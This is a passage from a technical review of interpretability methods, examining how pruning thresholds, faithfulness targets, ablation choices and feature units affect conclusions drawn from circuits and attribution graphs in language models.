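The high-target half of the reversal held up well. In the main series of runs, Elimadi trained six models adversarially at different strengths, and four passed a check that their resistance was genuine. All four needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges to reach 90%, and 2,000 to reach 95%. In a further pair, which continued training on a different body of text, the model with standard training needed 8,000 edges to reach 95% and the one with adversarial training needed 2,000.

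The finding for low targets is less certain. One of the six adversarially trained models needed 512 edges to reach 70%, the same as the standard model. In the pair trained on different text, the order was reversed, with the standard model needing 1,000 edges and the adversarially trained one 512. The safest reading is that adversarial training makes highly faithful circuits smaller on this task but has no consistent effect on partial ones.

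Even the first part needs some caution, because Elimadi compared all six models in the main series with a single standard model and didn't measure how much a repeat of the standard training run would vary. Each circuit measurement also uses one fixed set of 200 prompts, without resampling, so we don't know how much of a 4-point difference could be noise.

### When a study uses a single target

With an 80% target, a study would have found no difference between Elimadi's two main models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used that target throughout *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They followed Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training on 300 billion tokens. For each model, training snapshot and task, they scored edges with EAP-IG, selected them greedily, and looked for the smallest circuit with at least 80% of the full model's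 performance.

Circuits in larger models had more nodes on average. The correlation between model size and average circuit size was between 0.6 and 0.9 on the four tasks. Circuit size also varied widely during training, with no clear pattern by model or task.

Both findings could depend on the target. If a larger model's curve flattens just below 80% and a smaller model's just above it, the larger model will seem to need a far bigger circuit, even if the two are nearly equal at 75%. The same effect could occur between two snapshots of one model and might explain some of the unexplained variation. A larger model also has more heads and blocks, so its circuits would be bigger even if they used the same share of them. The correlations may still be right, but a second target would have been a useful check.

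The shape of the curve also affects whether the search finds the smallest circuit that meets the target. Tigges and colleagues used binary search, which tests a middle-sized circuit and then, depending on the result, searches only larger or only smaller ones. This works if faithfulness never falls as the circuit grows. On the curve that reaches 0.97, drops to 0.92 and recovers, a search for 95% that tested 4,000 edges would move to larger circuits and miss the one with 2,000. The published curves for indirect object identification cross 80% only once, so the problem may be less common at that target.

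The search also stopped at 5% of a model's edges. In GPT-2 Small, that would be about 1,600 edges, too few for Elimadi's standard model to reach even 90%, so a comparison within that limit couldn't have shown the large difference at 95%.

Tigges and colleagues' main conclusion depends much less on circuit size. They argue that models keep solving indirect object identification by the same steps throughout training, even as the heads that perform those steps change. To test this, they measured how much of the model's performance depended on each step. For example, the heads that copy the right name or suppress the wrong one accounted for more than 70% of the effect at the last step. Changing the 80% target might add or remove minor heads, but such large effects would probably remain.

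### An accuracy score that hardly moves

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) reports a case where the threshold makes very little difference. Its graphs are much coarser than those in the other studies, since each node is a whole turn in a conversation between a user, an AI model and software tools such as a booking system. The method takes a claim in one of the model's answers, finds the earlier turns that contributed most to it, and repeats this for those turns.

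At each node, Tang and colleagues keep every edge whose score is at least α times the highest score there. With scores of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08, their default of α = 0.85 keeps only the first edge, and α = 0.6 keeps the first two. Unlike a fixed cut-off τ, this rule always keeps at least one edge at each node, and scaling all of a node's scores up or down doesn't change which edges it keeps.

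For this task, Tang and colleagues compare their edges with an answer key, a set of graphs that mark which earlier turns each claim depends on. They measure agreement by an F1 score, which combines the share of drawn edges that are correct with the share of correct edges that are drawn. On 190 claims from held-out conversations, F1 varied by less than 0.025 as α went from 0.65 to 0.90. It peaked at 0.736 (α = 0.85) with one way of scoring edges and at 0.747 (α = 0.70) with another.

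The likely reason is a gap between the score of the strongest edge at a node and the score of the next. If the two score 0.12 and 0.05, for example, every α from 0.65 to 0.90 keeps only the first. It fits this explanation that allowing two edges per node instead of one raised F1 only from 0.729 to 0.736, and that allowing a third changed almost nothing, since a third edge hardly ever passed the threshold.

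Accuracy changes little as α varies within a broad range, but it still depends on having a threshold. Without one, keeping the top three edges at every node lowered F1 to 0.490, because the graphs filled up with wrong edges.

Part of the graph also doesn't depend on α. When the trace reaches a tool's output, a fixed rule links it to the turn in which the model called that tool. Such links are common in the conversations used for the sweep. On other conversations from the same source, they accounted for more than half of the F1 improvement over a method that looks back only one step. These links would keep F1 somewhat steady no matter how α changed the other edges.

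F1 can stay the same even when the graph changes substantially. If the key has 10 edges, a graph with 6 edges, all correct, has an F1 of 0.75, and so does a graph with 14 edges, 9 of them correct. Lowering α can therefore more than double the size of the graph without changing F1, because the new correct edges offset the new mistakes.

Language models produced most of the answer key. Four models annotated the graphs independently, a vote settled most disagreements, and people reviewed samples and the hardest cases. Tang and colleagues point out that the key is a standard for where information in a conversation came from, not for the causes inside the model. Their sweep shows that the choice of threshold can be unimportant when strong and weak edges are clearly separated. Ordinary circuits have no such key, and it is not known how often their scores separate this clearly.

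### Comparing edges within a layer or across the whole graph

The effect of a threshold also depends on which edges are compared with one another. Ferrando and Voita's τ and the α in Tokengeist compare edges at a single node, while Ameisen and colleagues rank edges across the whole graph. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, prune edges layer by layer, which is between the two.

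Tan and colleagues study models' mistakes on standard benchmarks, in some cases with prompts of more than 10,000 tokens. For each mistake, they take the first wrong token and an alternative that would have corrected the answer, and trace the gap between the two logits back through the model. Each node of the graph is the model's state at one position and layer. They drop nodes whose relevance (their contribution to the gap) is below 0.01 in absolute value, then prune edges with a cumulative threshold of 0.85 in each layer.

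Suppose one layer has edges of strength 10, 5, 3 and 2, and another has edges of 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Rule | Edges kept in the strong layer | Edges kept in the weak layer |
|---|---|---|
| 85% of the whole graph's total | 4 | 0 |
| 85% of each layer's total | 3 | 3 |
| 95% of the whole graph's total | 4 | 1 |
| 95% of each layer's total | 4 | 4 |

At 85%, the global rule keeps edges only in the strong layer, which splits the graph in two. The per-layer rule keeps a path through both layers. It also gives them the same number of edges, although one layer carries ten times as much as the other, so an analyst can't infer from the drawing that the two layers matter equally.

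Loosening a per-layer threshold adds edges in every layer, while loosening a global one can connect a layer that was empty at the previous setting. It is therefore risky to conclude from a single global threshold that nothing happens in the empty layers.

The total absolute contribution can differ between layers even when the net effect is the same, because large positive and negative contributions may cancel. In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, the final gap is 5.25 logits, but the relevance of a single competing token reaches 14 in one layer. A global rule based on absolute values would keep more of the graph in layers where strong contributions oppose each other, while a per-layer rule would not.

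If the fixed cut-off of 0.01 for nodes applies to relevance in logits, as the example suggests, it would also introduce a bias, because it would be stricter for mistakes that the model made by a narrow margin. The cut-off is about 0.2% of a gap of 5.25 but 1% of a gap of 1, the smallest that Tan and colleagues accept.

Most of Tan and colleagues' conclusions don't depend on either threshold. On three of the four benchmarks, they could explain most mistakes from a heatmap of each input token's contribution, which they compute before building the graph. Pruning could matter most for the mistakes where they found no clue in either the heatmap or the graph, which were especially common in mathematics. They think the graph's nodes are too coarse for such cases. That is plausible for arithmetic, but omitting weak edges can also hide a clue that depends on many of them.

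### Which claims survive, and what to report

Claims about the strongest edges change least when the threshold moves. If an edge enters the graph at the strictest setting and stays at every looser one, its presence doesn't depend on which of those settings the analyst chose. For each edge that matters to the argument, analysts can report the entry point. An entry point of k = 12 is more useful than saying the edge is in the top 1,000, and unlike a survival score, it doesn't depend on which other settings the analyst tried. If the selection rule can swap edges, there may be no single entry point, and the best substitute is a small grid showing whether the edge is present at each setting.

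It is harder to show that an edge is absent, because a missing edge has only failed to pass one cut-off. A report of a missing edge should therefore give the edge's score, or at least the loosest setting at which it was still missing. Graph size is the least reliable result, and a count of nodes or edges means little without the rule and setting that produced it. When Ameisen and colleagues pruned their acronym graph at four thresholds, its size ranged from 27 to 236 nodes.

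If one model needs fewer edges than another at every target, its circuit is smaller whichever target is chosen. If the curves of edge count against target cross, the ranking depends on the target. Researchers should therefore publish both curves on a common grid, with intervals from resampling the prompts, and say whether the stated size is the smallest at which the circuit reaches the target or the size from which it stays above the target. Those who report Jaccard similarity should also give the sizes of both graphs, since a difference in size alone can produce a low value.

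The report should also state how the method scores edges, whether it ranks them by node, by layer or over the whole graph, whether it rescales scores between stages, and which nodes it exempts, because these details change the ranking. It should explain how the researchers chose the default setting and on what data. Tang and colleagues, for instance, chose α on conversations left out of their main results, so they couldn't tune it to those results.

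Computing time is rarely a good reason to leave out a threshold sweep. Pruning an existing attribution graph again is fast, and Parekh's whole procedure added only 0.19 seconds, or 5.5%, to the time for a single graph. Faithfulness curves take longer because every circuit size requires new runs of the model. But an analyst who searches for the smallest circuit that meets one faithfulness target has already measured faithfulness at several sizes, and can publish those measurements without running the model again.

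## Does the model still give the same output when only the strongest edges are kept?

To test whether the edges that survive pruning are enough to produce the prediction, an analyst has to run the model again with every other edge switched off and compare the new output with the original. Changing the threshold only shows how much the graph depends on its settings.

### Running the model on the retained edges alone

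To test this, the analyst runs the model with the vector on each edge multiplied by 1 if the graph keeps the edge and by 0 if it doesn't. The effects of removing edges build up from layer to layer. A retained head receives a residual stream that lacks most of its usual contributions, so it may pass on a different vector from the one that gave its edge a high score. A graph made of the strongest edges can therefore fail to reproduce the model's original output.

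The result also depends on how many edges the analyst deletes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared a test that kept only the selected edges with one that kept every edge leaving any component with at least one selected edge. The looser test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Kervadec and colleagues delete individual edges, and they measure the damage by total variation distance:

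δ(P, Q) = ½ Σᵥ |P(v) − Q(v)|

P(v) is the probability that the full model gives to token v, and Q(v) is the probability it gives when only the retained edges are active. The distance between P and Q is the amount of probability that would have to move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no token has nonzero probability in both.

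Suppose only three tokens are possible, and two pruned graphs give the following probabilities.

| Next token | Full model | Graph A | Graph B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| "John" | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| "them" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Distance from full model | – | 0.40 | 0.06 |

Graph A would pass a check of the top token, since "Mary" still comes first. But language models often generate text by sampling tokens according to their probabilities, and "John" would now come up 5% of the time instead of 40%. Graph B would fail the same check, although its distribution is much closer to the original.

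KL divergence also compares whole distributions, but a single unlikely token can make it very large. If the full model gives a token a probability of one in a million, KL divergence grows without limit as the pruned graph's probability for that token approaches zero. The same change raises total variation distance by at most one in a million.

### The evidence for dense computation

Kervadec and colleagues ran this test on 13 models from the Qwen, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They used 5,000 fragments, averaging 20 words, from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They traced each prediction back at 15 thresholds, from 0.0000001 to 1, and scored each edge by the L1 norm of its vector instead of by proximity.

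To summarise the results for one input, they plot error against graph size and take the area under the curve, which they call computation density:

ρ = ∫₀¹ ε(s) ds

Here s is the share of edges kept, and ε(s) is the total variation distance when that share is kept. ρ is 0.5 if ε(s) falls linearly from 1 for an empty graph to 0 for the full graph, and 0.05 if it falls linearly from 1 to 0 by the time the graph has 10% of the edges.

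On average, the error fell roughly linearly as graphs grew, with no sudden drop that made a small graph good enough. This pattern was the same across models. In OLMo2-7B, graphs at τ = 0.001 contained 30% of the edges on average, and at best they reproduced the tokens that make up the top 20% of the probability, which can be just the most likely token.

Density varied a lot between inputs, with most values near the middle of the range. One input with a density of 0.8 ended with "Then" at the start of a new sentence, where many continuations are possible. The same inputs tended to be dense in different models, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.48 between pairs of models. Density correlated only weakly with a model's uncertainty about the next token, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.28.

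In another experiment, five models continued 660 prompts by 30 tokens each, and the researchers fitted a regression to predict density from each word's frequency and position. Rarer words needed more edges in all five models. Density fell as the text got longer in three models and stayed fairly flat in the other two.

Kervadec and colleagues argue that these results call the search for small circuits into question.

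### Why a failed search can't prove density

The search may miss a smaller graph that also reproduces the output, so the sizes that Kervadec and colleagues measured are upper bounds on the size of the smallest sufficient graph. They acknowledge that a better selection method could give a lower density.

Later in 2026, in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues replaced the threshold with a greedy search that starts from the output and stops at a set number of edges.

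| | First study | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13, with 0.5–13 billion parameters | 10, with 7–14 billion parameters |
| Average input | 20 words | 40 words |
| Graph sizes | 15 thresholds | 26 fixed sizes, from 0.001% of edges |
| Edge score | L1 norm | L1 norm as a share of the total at the node it feeds |
| Share of edges tested | 30% (OLMo2-7B) | 1% |
| Top share of probability recovered | up to 20% | 40–60% |

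The error now fell steeply as the share of edges kept rose from 0.01% to 1%, and keeping about 0.1% was enough to recover the most likely token. This result makes the first study's main claim, that computation is generally dense, hard to defend.

The new search rule can't explain the difference by itself. A search that always takes the highest-scoring available edge takes every edge it can reach above τ before any below it, so with the same scores it would produce each threshold graph along the way. Longer inputs don't explain much either. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of edges, so the same graph's share of the total would fall by at most a factor of four.

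A seemingly minor change in the scoring more likely explains why the answer changed from dense to sparse. According to the published formulas, the first study compared the raw lengths of vectors across the whole model, which favours places where all the vectors are long. The follow-up compares each vector with the others that feed the same node.

The comparisons between inputs held up much better. In the follow-up, the average correlation between models was 0.52, and rarer words and less certain predictions were again associated with higher density. A flawed selector can make every graph too large while still leaving the inputs in roughly the right order.

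Even so, 0.1% can be a lot of edges. Kervadec and colleagues calculate that a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 5 million edges on a 100-token input, so 0.1% is about 5,000 and 1% is about 50,000. Recovering more than 60% of the probability takes about ten times as many edges again. The most likely token seems to depend on a small part of the graph, while the full distribution depends on much more of it.

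The 0.1% graphs also have a different mix of edges from the full graph. In Qwen3-14B, attention edges make up over 99% of the full graph but only about half of the 0.1% graph, and about 80% of the 0.1% graph's edges are in the earlier layers. The shares of attention edges and later layers grow as more edges are kept.

### What zeroing an edge takes away

An edge's vector often has a part that is nearly the same on every prompt. Setting the edge to zero removes this part too. Later layers were trained with it present, so without it they may behave in ways they never would in normal use.

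*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on choosing between two answers to questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The activations barely varied between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 compared with a typical size of 2.53. The model depended on the neurons' constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about the particular question.

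Kervadec and colleagues' test sets deleted edges to zero, which removes even their average contribution. Nearly all edges are deleted when the graph is small, so these missing averages could account for much of the error. If each deleted edge kept its average value, smaller graphs might pass. The researchers got similar results with a milder version that removes attention edges before the softmax, so that the head's remaining weights grow to compensate. This only partly answers the objection, because larger weights on the remaining edges don't restore what the deleted ones usually contributed. They leave replacement by averages to future work because it is difficult with so many edges.

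The target is also harder to meet than in most circuit studies. A circuit for the sentence about Mary and John only has to preserve the gap between the model's scores for two names, while these graphs have to reproduce the probabilities of the whole vocabulary on ordinary text. A model can therefore need a dense graph on Wikitext but only a small circuit for a narrow task, although narrow tasks can also need large circuits. At a 95% target, Elimadi's standard GPT-2 Small model needed 16,000 of its 32,491 edges.

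Kervadec and colleagues reply that the full distribution, though harder to match, is the right target because a degenerate graph can satisfy a simple task measure. For example, a graph that preserves only the most likely token can lead to repetitive text. This is a good reason to use the full distribution for claims about how a model generates text, but the narrower measure seems fair for claims about how it picks one name over another.

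They also explain that they didn't use activation patching, which would avoid zeros, because ordinary text has no natural contrast prompt and patching millions of edges one by one would take too long. Even without patching, testing the graphs was the slowest step. For a model with 13 billion parameters, they estimate that scoring and tracing 5,000 inputs takes about six days, and that running the model on the resulting graphs takes another 66 days on one GPU.

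### Passing both tests without being unique

Kervadec and colleagues also tested whether the retained edges were necessary by removing only those edges. They left the residual connections in place, since cutting those would ruin the output anyway. In the first study, the output degraded more than when they removed random edges. In the follow-up, removing fewer than 0.01% of the edges had little effect, but the error rose quickly beyond that point.

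They conclude that these edges are necessary. The model does seem to depend on them when it runs, but a completely different set of edges might also produce the output. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two circuits in GPT-2 that illustrate this. Their method trains an on/off mask for every edge, as edge pruning does, and adds a penalty for using edges from circuits it has already found. The table gives the results on indirect object identification, where guessing between the two names would be right half the time.

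| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy with only these edges | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with only these edges removed | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Both circuits are sufficient, and removing either one reduces the model's performance to chance. Yet they share only 96 edges, a Jaccard similarity of 0.04. A circuit can therefore pass both tests without being the only explanation.

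Removing circuit A lowers accuracy even though 93% of circuit B's edges remain and B can do the task alone. Either B needs the 96 edges it shares with A, or the roughly 30,000 edges outside both circuits interfere with B when A is missing. The search also rewards circuits whose removal damages performance, which partly explains the low accuracy in the last row.

The overlap is small, but it is twice the roughly 46 edges that two random sets of these sizes would share. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe it as close to chance and take it as evidence against a common mechanism. The shared edges are also unusually important. Over 20 runs of the search, the circuits averaged about 930 edges, and 11 edges appeared in all 20. Keeping only those 11 edges gave an accuracy of over 90%, and keeping only three of them gave 86.7%.

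The three edges form a path from the input through the first feed-forward block and a late attention head to the output. Chen and colleagues argue that even this path is not essential. When they barred the search from using any of the three edges, it found no circuit that reached 80% on the whole task. It succeeded only after they split the task in two by the order of the names. So most of each circuit can vary, but this path is hard to avoid without redefining the task.

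Removing any one of the same three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%.

### Why there are so many sufficient circuits

Chen and colleagues explain mathematically why different sets of edges can give the same output. If the output is roughly a sum of edge contributions, any set with nearly the same sum gives the same answer. The number of possible sets grows extremely fast with the number of edges. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 edges from 40, so many of these sets will have nearly equal sums.

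This argument makes alternative circuits likely in any large network, whatever its organisation. It also makes a sufficient circuit weaker evidence of how the model produced its output, since a search over so many combinations may find one that works for reasons unrelated to the model's original run. Chen and colleagues believe their alternative circuits are already active in normal operation, unlike backup components that take over only after damage. But testing a circuit in isolation can't show how much the model relied on it in a normal run.

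Edge pruning finds more similar circuits across runs when its training target is stricter. When Chen and colleagues trained it only to get the right name, the two least similar circuits from different runs had a Jaccard similarity of 0.06. When they trained it to match the full output distribution, the lowest similarity was 0.34. These circuits were also larger, with about 500 edges instead of 320, but that is unlikely to explain such a big difference. The result is another reason to prefer full distributions, as Kervadec and colleagues do.

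Two circuits can also have different edges and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of repeating a sequence of tokens, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits had different edges, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger, but edges specific to one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

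As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to switch between two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. Their procedure correctly detected that the circuits for the two rules worked differently, so its failure to find a difference in the repetition task is reasonably good evidence that there wasn't a large one.

By contrast, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 136 pairs of variants of the same task, across four tasks and three models, and finds that a circuit from one variant often fails on the other. An analyst can't distinguish this case from the repetition task by looking at a list of edges, and has to run each circuit on the other's inputs.

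Alternatives are also more common when the model is less confident. In another experiment, Yavuz changed models' answers to two-step questions by overwriting 12 neurons, then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the answer in 13 of the 15 cases where the original answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more.

Simple arithmetic could explain this pattern. If each neuron shifts the gap by 0.5 logits, four neurons are enough to overcome a lead of 1.9, so 12 neurons contain three separate groups that can each do it. A lead of 4.9 takes ten neurons, and the remaining two are too few to form a second group. Yavuz also chose the dividing line of 4 after seeing some of the results, which is a reason for some caution about the exact counts.

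### Circuits that serve every task

A circuit can be small and important without revealing much about the task it came from. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions.

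For each task, one study scored the parts of the model with EAP-IG on 1,000 examples and kept the top-scoring 10% of parts for each example. The task's circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of these sets. The study did this once with whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and once with individual neurons from the feed-forward blocks.

They then measured consistency and specificity. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is the drop in accuracy when they ablate the task's own circuit, minus the average drop when they ablate the circuits of the other five tasks.

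| | Heads and feed-forward blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity, setting parts to zero | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity, using average values | 1.6 points | 36.1 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks were very consistent, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were specific to their task, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example to the next. Whether removed components were replaced with zeros or averages hardly mattered here, unlike in Yavuz's experiment with capitals. On one model, the researchers repeated the analysis with learned features instead of neurons and found much the same trade-off between consistency and specificity.

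The 10% cut-off partly explains why circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward blocks overlap. In Gemma 2 2B, it limits a circuit to about 24 heads and blocks, and 20 or more of these are feed-forward blocks. The model has only 26 feed-forward blocks, so two circuits with 22 each must share at least 18, whatever the tasks.

This can't be the whole explanation, because in the Llama and Qwen models heads outnumber blocks in the circuits and the overlap is much smaller, yet specificity is still between −0.6 and 2.7 points. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 parts appear in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them are feed-forward blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks do general work that every task depends on. If so, the circuits identify important parts of the model, but an analyst who studied only one task could mistake parts that every task uses for parts specific to that task.

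The scoring method affected the circuits more than the task did. Li and Subramani scored the heads and blocks with EAP-IG and again with relevance patching, which changes how gradients pass through the model. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56.

Combining examples can also remove the features that solve the task. On indirect object identification in Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead ablated each example's own top features, the probability of the correct name fell sharply. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

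## How much of the sparsity comes from the units in which the graph is drawn?

Li and Subramani's circuits were far less consistent between examples when built from neurons instead of heads and feed-forward blocks, for the same models and tasks. The choice of units also affects how sparse a graph looks, even before any threshold applies.

### Most of the reduction comes before pruning

Ameisen and colleagues trained 10 million features for the largest version of their 18-layer replacement model, and an average of 88 are active at each token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from 2024, they trained 30 million, of which 235 are active. Inactive features get no node, so about one possible node in 100,000 appears in the unpruned graph. Default pruning then removes about nine tenths of the remaining nodes.

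This sparsity comes from the loss that the features are trained to minimise. In simplified form, it is

loss = reconstruction error + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W‖ · a)

where a is a feature's activation, ‖W‖ is the length of the vectors it writes, and c and λ are settings. The first term penalises features for failing to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward blocks. The second penalises them for being active. Since tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature costs about λ however strong it is, so the penalty roughly counts active features. Raising λ leaves fewer of them active and makes the reconstruction worse. λ therefore does much the same job as a pruning threshold, but changing it means training the features again.

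The figure of one in 100,000 makes the method look better than it is, because it depends on how many features the researchers chose to train. If they had trained 20 million features and 88 were still active, the ratio would double but the graph would be no smaller. The model's own neurons are a fairer reference. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 feed-forward blocks of 14,336 neurons, or about 459,000 neurons per token. A graph of that model with 235 features per token would have one node for about every 2,000 neurons, still a far larger reduction than the tenfold one from pruning.

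The active features only approximate the blocks, with a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with features in place of its feed-forward blocks, without correcting the errors, its top token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts that the model found very easy or got wrong. Attribution graphs match the original output because error nodes add back what the features miss.

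The number of active features also affects the scores used to compare graphs. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four kinds of transcoder, the component that contains the learned features, on 100 prompts. The kind with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score. The paper attributes this to that transcoder's 452 active features per token, against 360 for the top-scoring kind, which gave influence more paths that avoid error nodes. A denser graph can apparently score well even if its features match the model less closely.

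Training more features also makes each one narrower. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Two graphs could therefore show the same step with different nodes, and comparing their node lists would make the mechanisms look different.

### A chain of seven steps that becomes one

The choice of units can change a graph's depth as well as its size. A per-layer feature writes only to the output of the layer it reads from, while a cross-layer feature can also write to the outputs of all later layers. On the same prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 3.7 with per-layer features and 2.3 with cross-layer features.

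Much of the difference comes from amplification, where several layers in a row strengthen the same signal. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In the cross-layer graph, features in the first layer replace the whole chain.

For example, suppose layer 1 writes a signal of strength 1, and layers 2 and 3 each add a copy of whatever signal is already in the stream.

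| | Layer 1 adds | Layer 2 adds | Layer 3 adds | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Model with layer 2's addition removed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cross-layer prediction for that removal | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Per-layer features would form a chain of three and correctly predict a final strength of 2 after the removal. A single cross-layer feature that writes 1, 1 and 2 fits the normal run just as well with a third of the nodes. But its write to layer 3 doesn't depend on what happened at layer 2, so it predicts the wrong final strength after an intervention there.

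There is a good case for using the shorter graph as a summary. Six further copies of "Copenhagen" don't help show which information mattered, and an analyst would probably merge them by hand. A long chain is also fragile, because the analyst can't trace back past a missing feature. If each link had a 10% chance of being missing, a seven-link chain would be complete less than half the time.

The cross-layer graph may omit steps that the model really takes. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other over later layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if the original model does the same thing, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to its mechanism. The per-layer graph isn't an exact account of the model either, since its features are also learned approximations. I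 would trust either graph more on what information the model used than on how many steps it took. Determining the number of steps requires interventions at individual layers.

Under a cumulative threshold, a long chain of features can also push another major branch out of the graph, because the chain's influence is counted again at each node. Suppose 55% of a prediction traces back through a chain of seven features to one token, and 45% traces back through a single feature to another token. The first branch has eight nodes with an influence of 0.55 each, and the second has two with 0.45 each, for a total of 5.3. At an 80% threshold, the pruning rule keeps seven nodes from the first branch and none from the second. If one feature replaces the chain of seven, the total falls to 2.0, and the same threshold keeps both nodes of the first branch and one from the second.

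### What stays missing at every threshold

Even with both thresholds set to 100%, the graph leaves out part of the computation because no node or edge represents it.

The graph's largest omission is how attention patterns form. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information a head moved but not why it read from a particular position. In one example, Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where option B is 1945. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question and to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

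Suppose an attention head gives the position of option B a weight of 0.9 because the model has recognised 1945 as the right year. The graph multiplies whatever the head moves from that position by 0.9 but treats the 0.9 as a constant, so it attributes none of that weight to the features that recognised the year. Ameisen and colleagues report that this makes their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts.

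Suppressed features are missing for a different reason. A feature with zero activation has no outgoing influence, but its inactivity can still matter. In Haiku, features for familiar people and facts suppress "can't answer" features. To understand why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan but not one about the invented Michael Batkin, an analyst needs to know what switched those "can't answer" features off. The researchers found them by comparing pairs of prompts, one about something known and one about something unknown, and focusing on features active on at least one prompt in each pair. They can add a suspected feature to the graph by hand, but first they have to pick it out from tens of millions.

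Error nodes appear in the graph, but they have no incoming edges and no interpretation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They think this may be unsurprising, since the text was so unlike the text they trained the features on. It is still a serious limit, because strange prompts are often the ones people most want to understand. A looser pruning threshold would only add more error nodes.

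### What later work has done about attention

Four months after the original study, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added explanations of attention patterns. They start from the fact that a head's attention score, before the softmax, depends on one vector from the position doing the reading (the query side) and one from the position it reads (the key side). If x and y are these two vectors, then

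score = xᵀ W y

where W is a fixed matrix for the head. Each vector is approximately a sum of features, so the score splits into one term for every pair of features, plus terms for biases and errors. If each position has 100 active features, there are 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of positions. Kamath and colleagues list the terms in order of size and read the largest, so this part of the analysis also needs a selection rule.

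On the multiple-choice question, the heads that carried the answer attended to positions with "correct answer" features. When the researchers suppressed those features at option B and injected them at another option, the model's answer changed. These findings supply much of what was missing from the original graph. But when the researchers tried to trace how the model had determined which answer was correct, error nodes hid the inputs from other positions.

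In another example, the heads can matter even when the features look alike. Haiku correctly answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Tracing back from either answer leads to rather generic features on the word "banana", which don't obviously explain why the answers differ. The difference is in the heads that carry the edges. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side changed the answer to "No".

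Kamath and colleagues had to change the units again to measure each head's part in an edge. An edge between features several layers apart can pass through chains of heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the distance. In a model with 32 heads per layer, an edge that spans five layers has about 39 million possible chains (33⁵, since the signal can pass through one of the heads or skip them all at each layer), before counting the positions it might visit. They avoid this by learning features for the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers.

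Explaining attention makes the graph more complete, but effects through the feed-forward blocks are no longer linear, so an edge weight may not hold for even a slightly different prompt. The graph is also harder to read because every path has to pass through every layer, which loses the short paths of the cross-layer graph.

The method still explains attention scores one position at a time. Softmax weights each position relative to the others, so a head may attend to "Sally" partly because its scores for other words were low. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the negative contributions to those scores by hand, but they have no automatic way to find the important ones.

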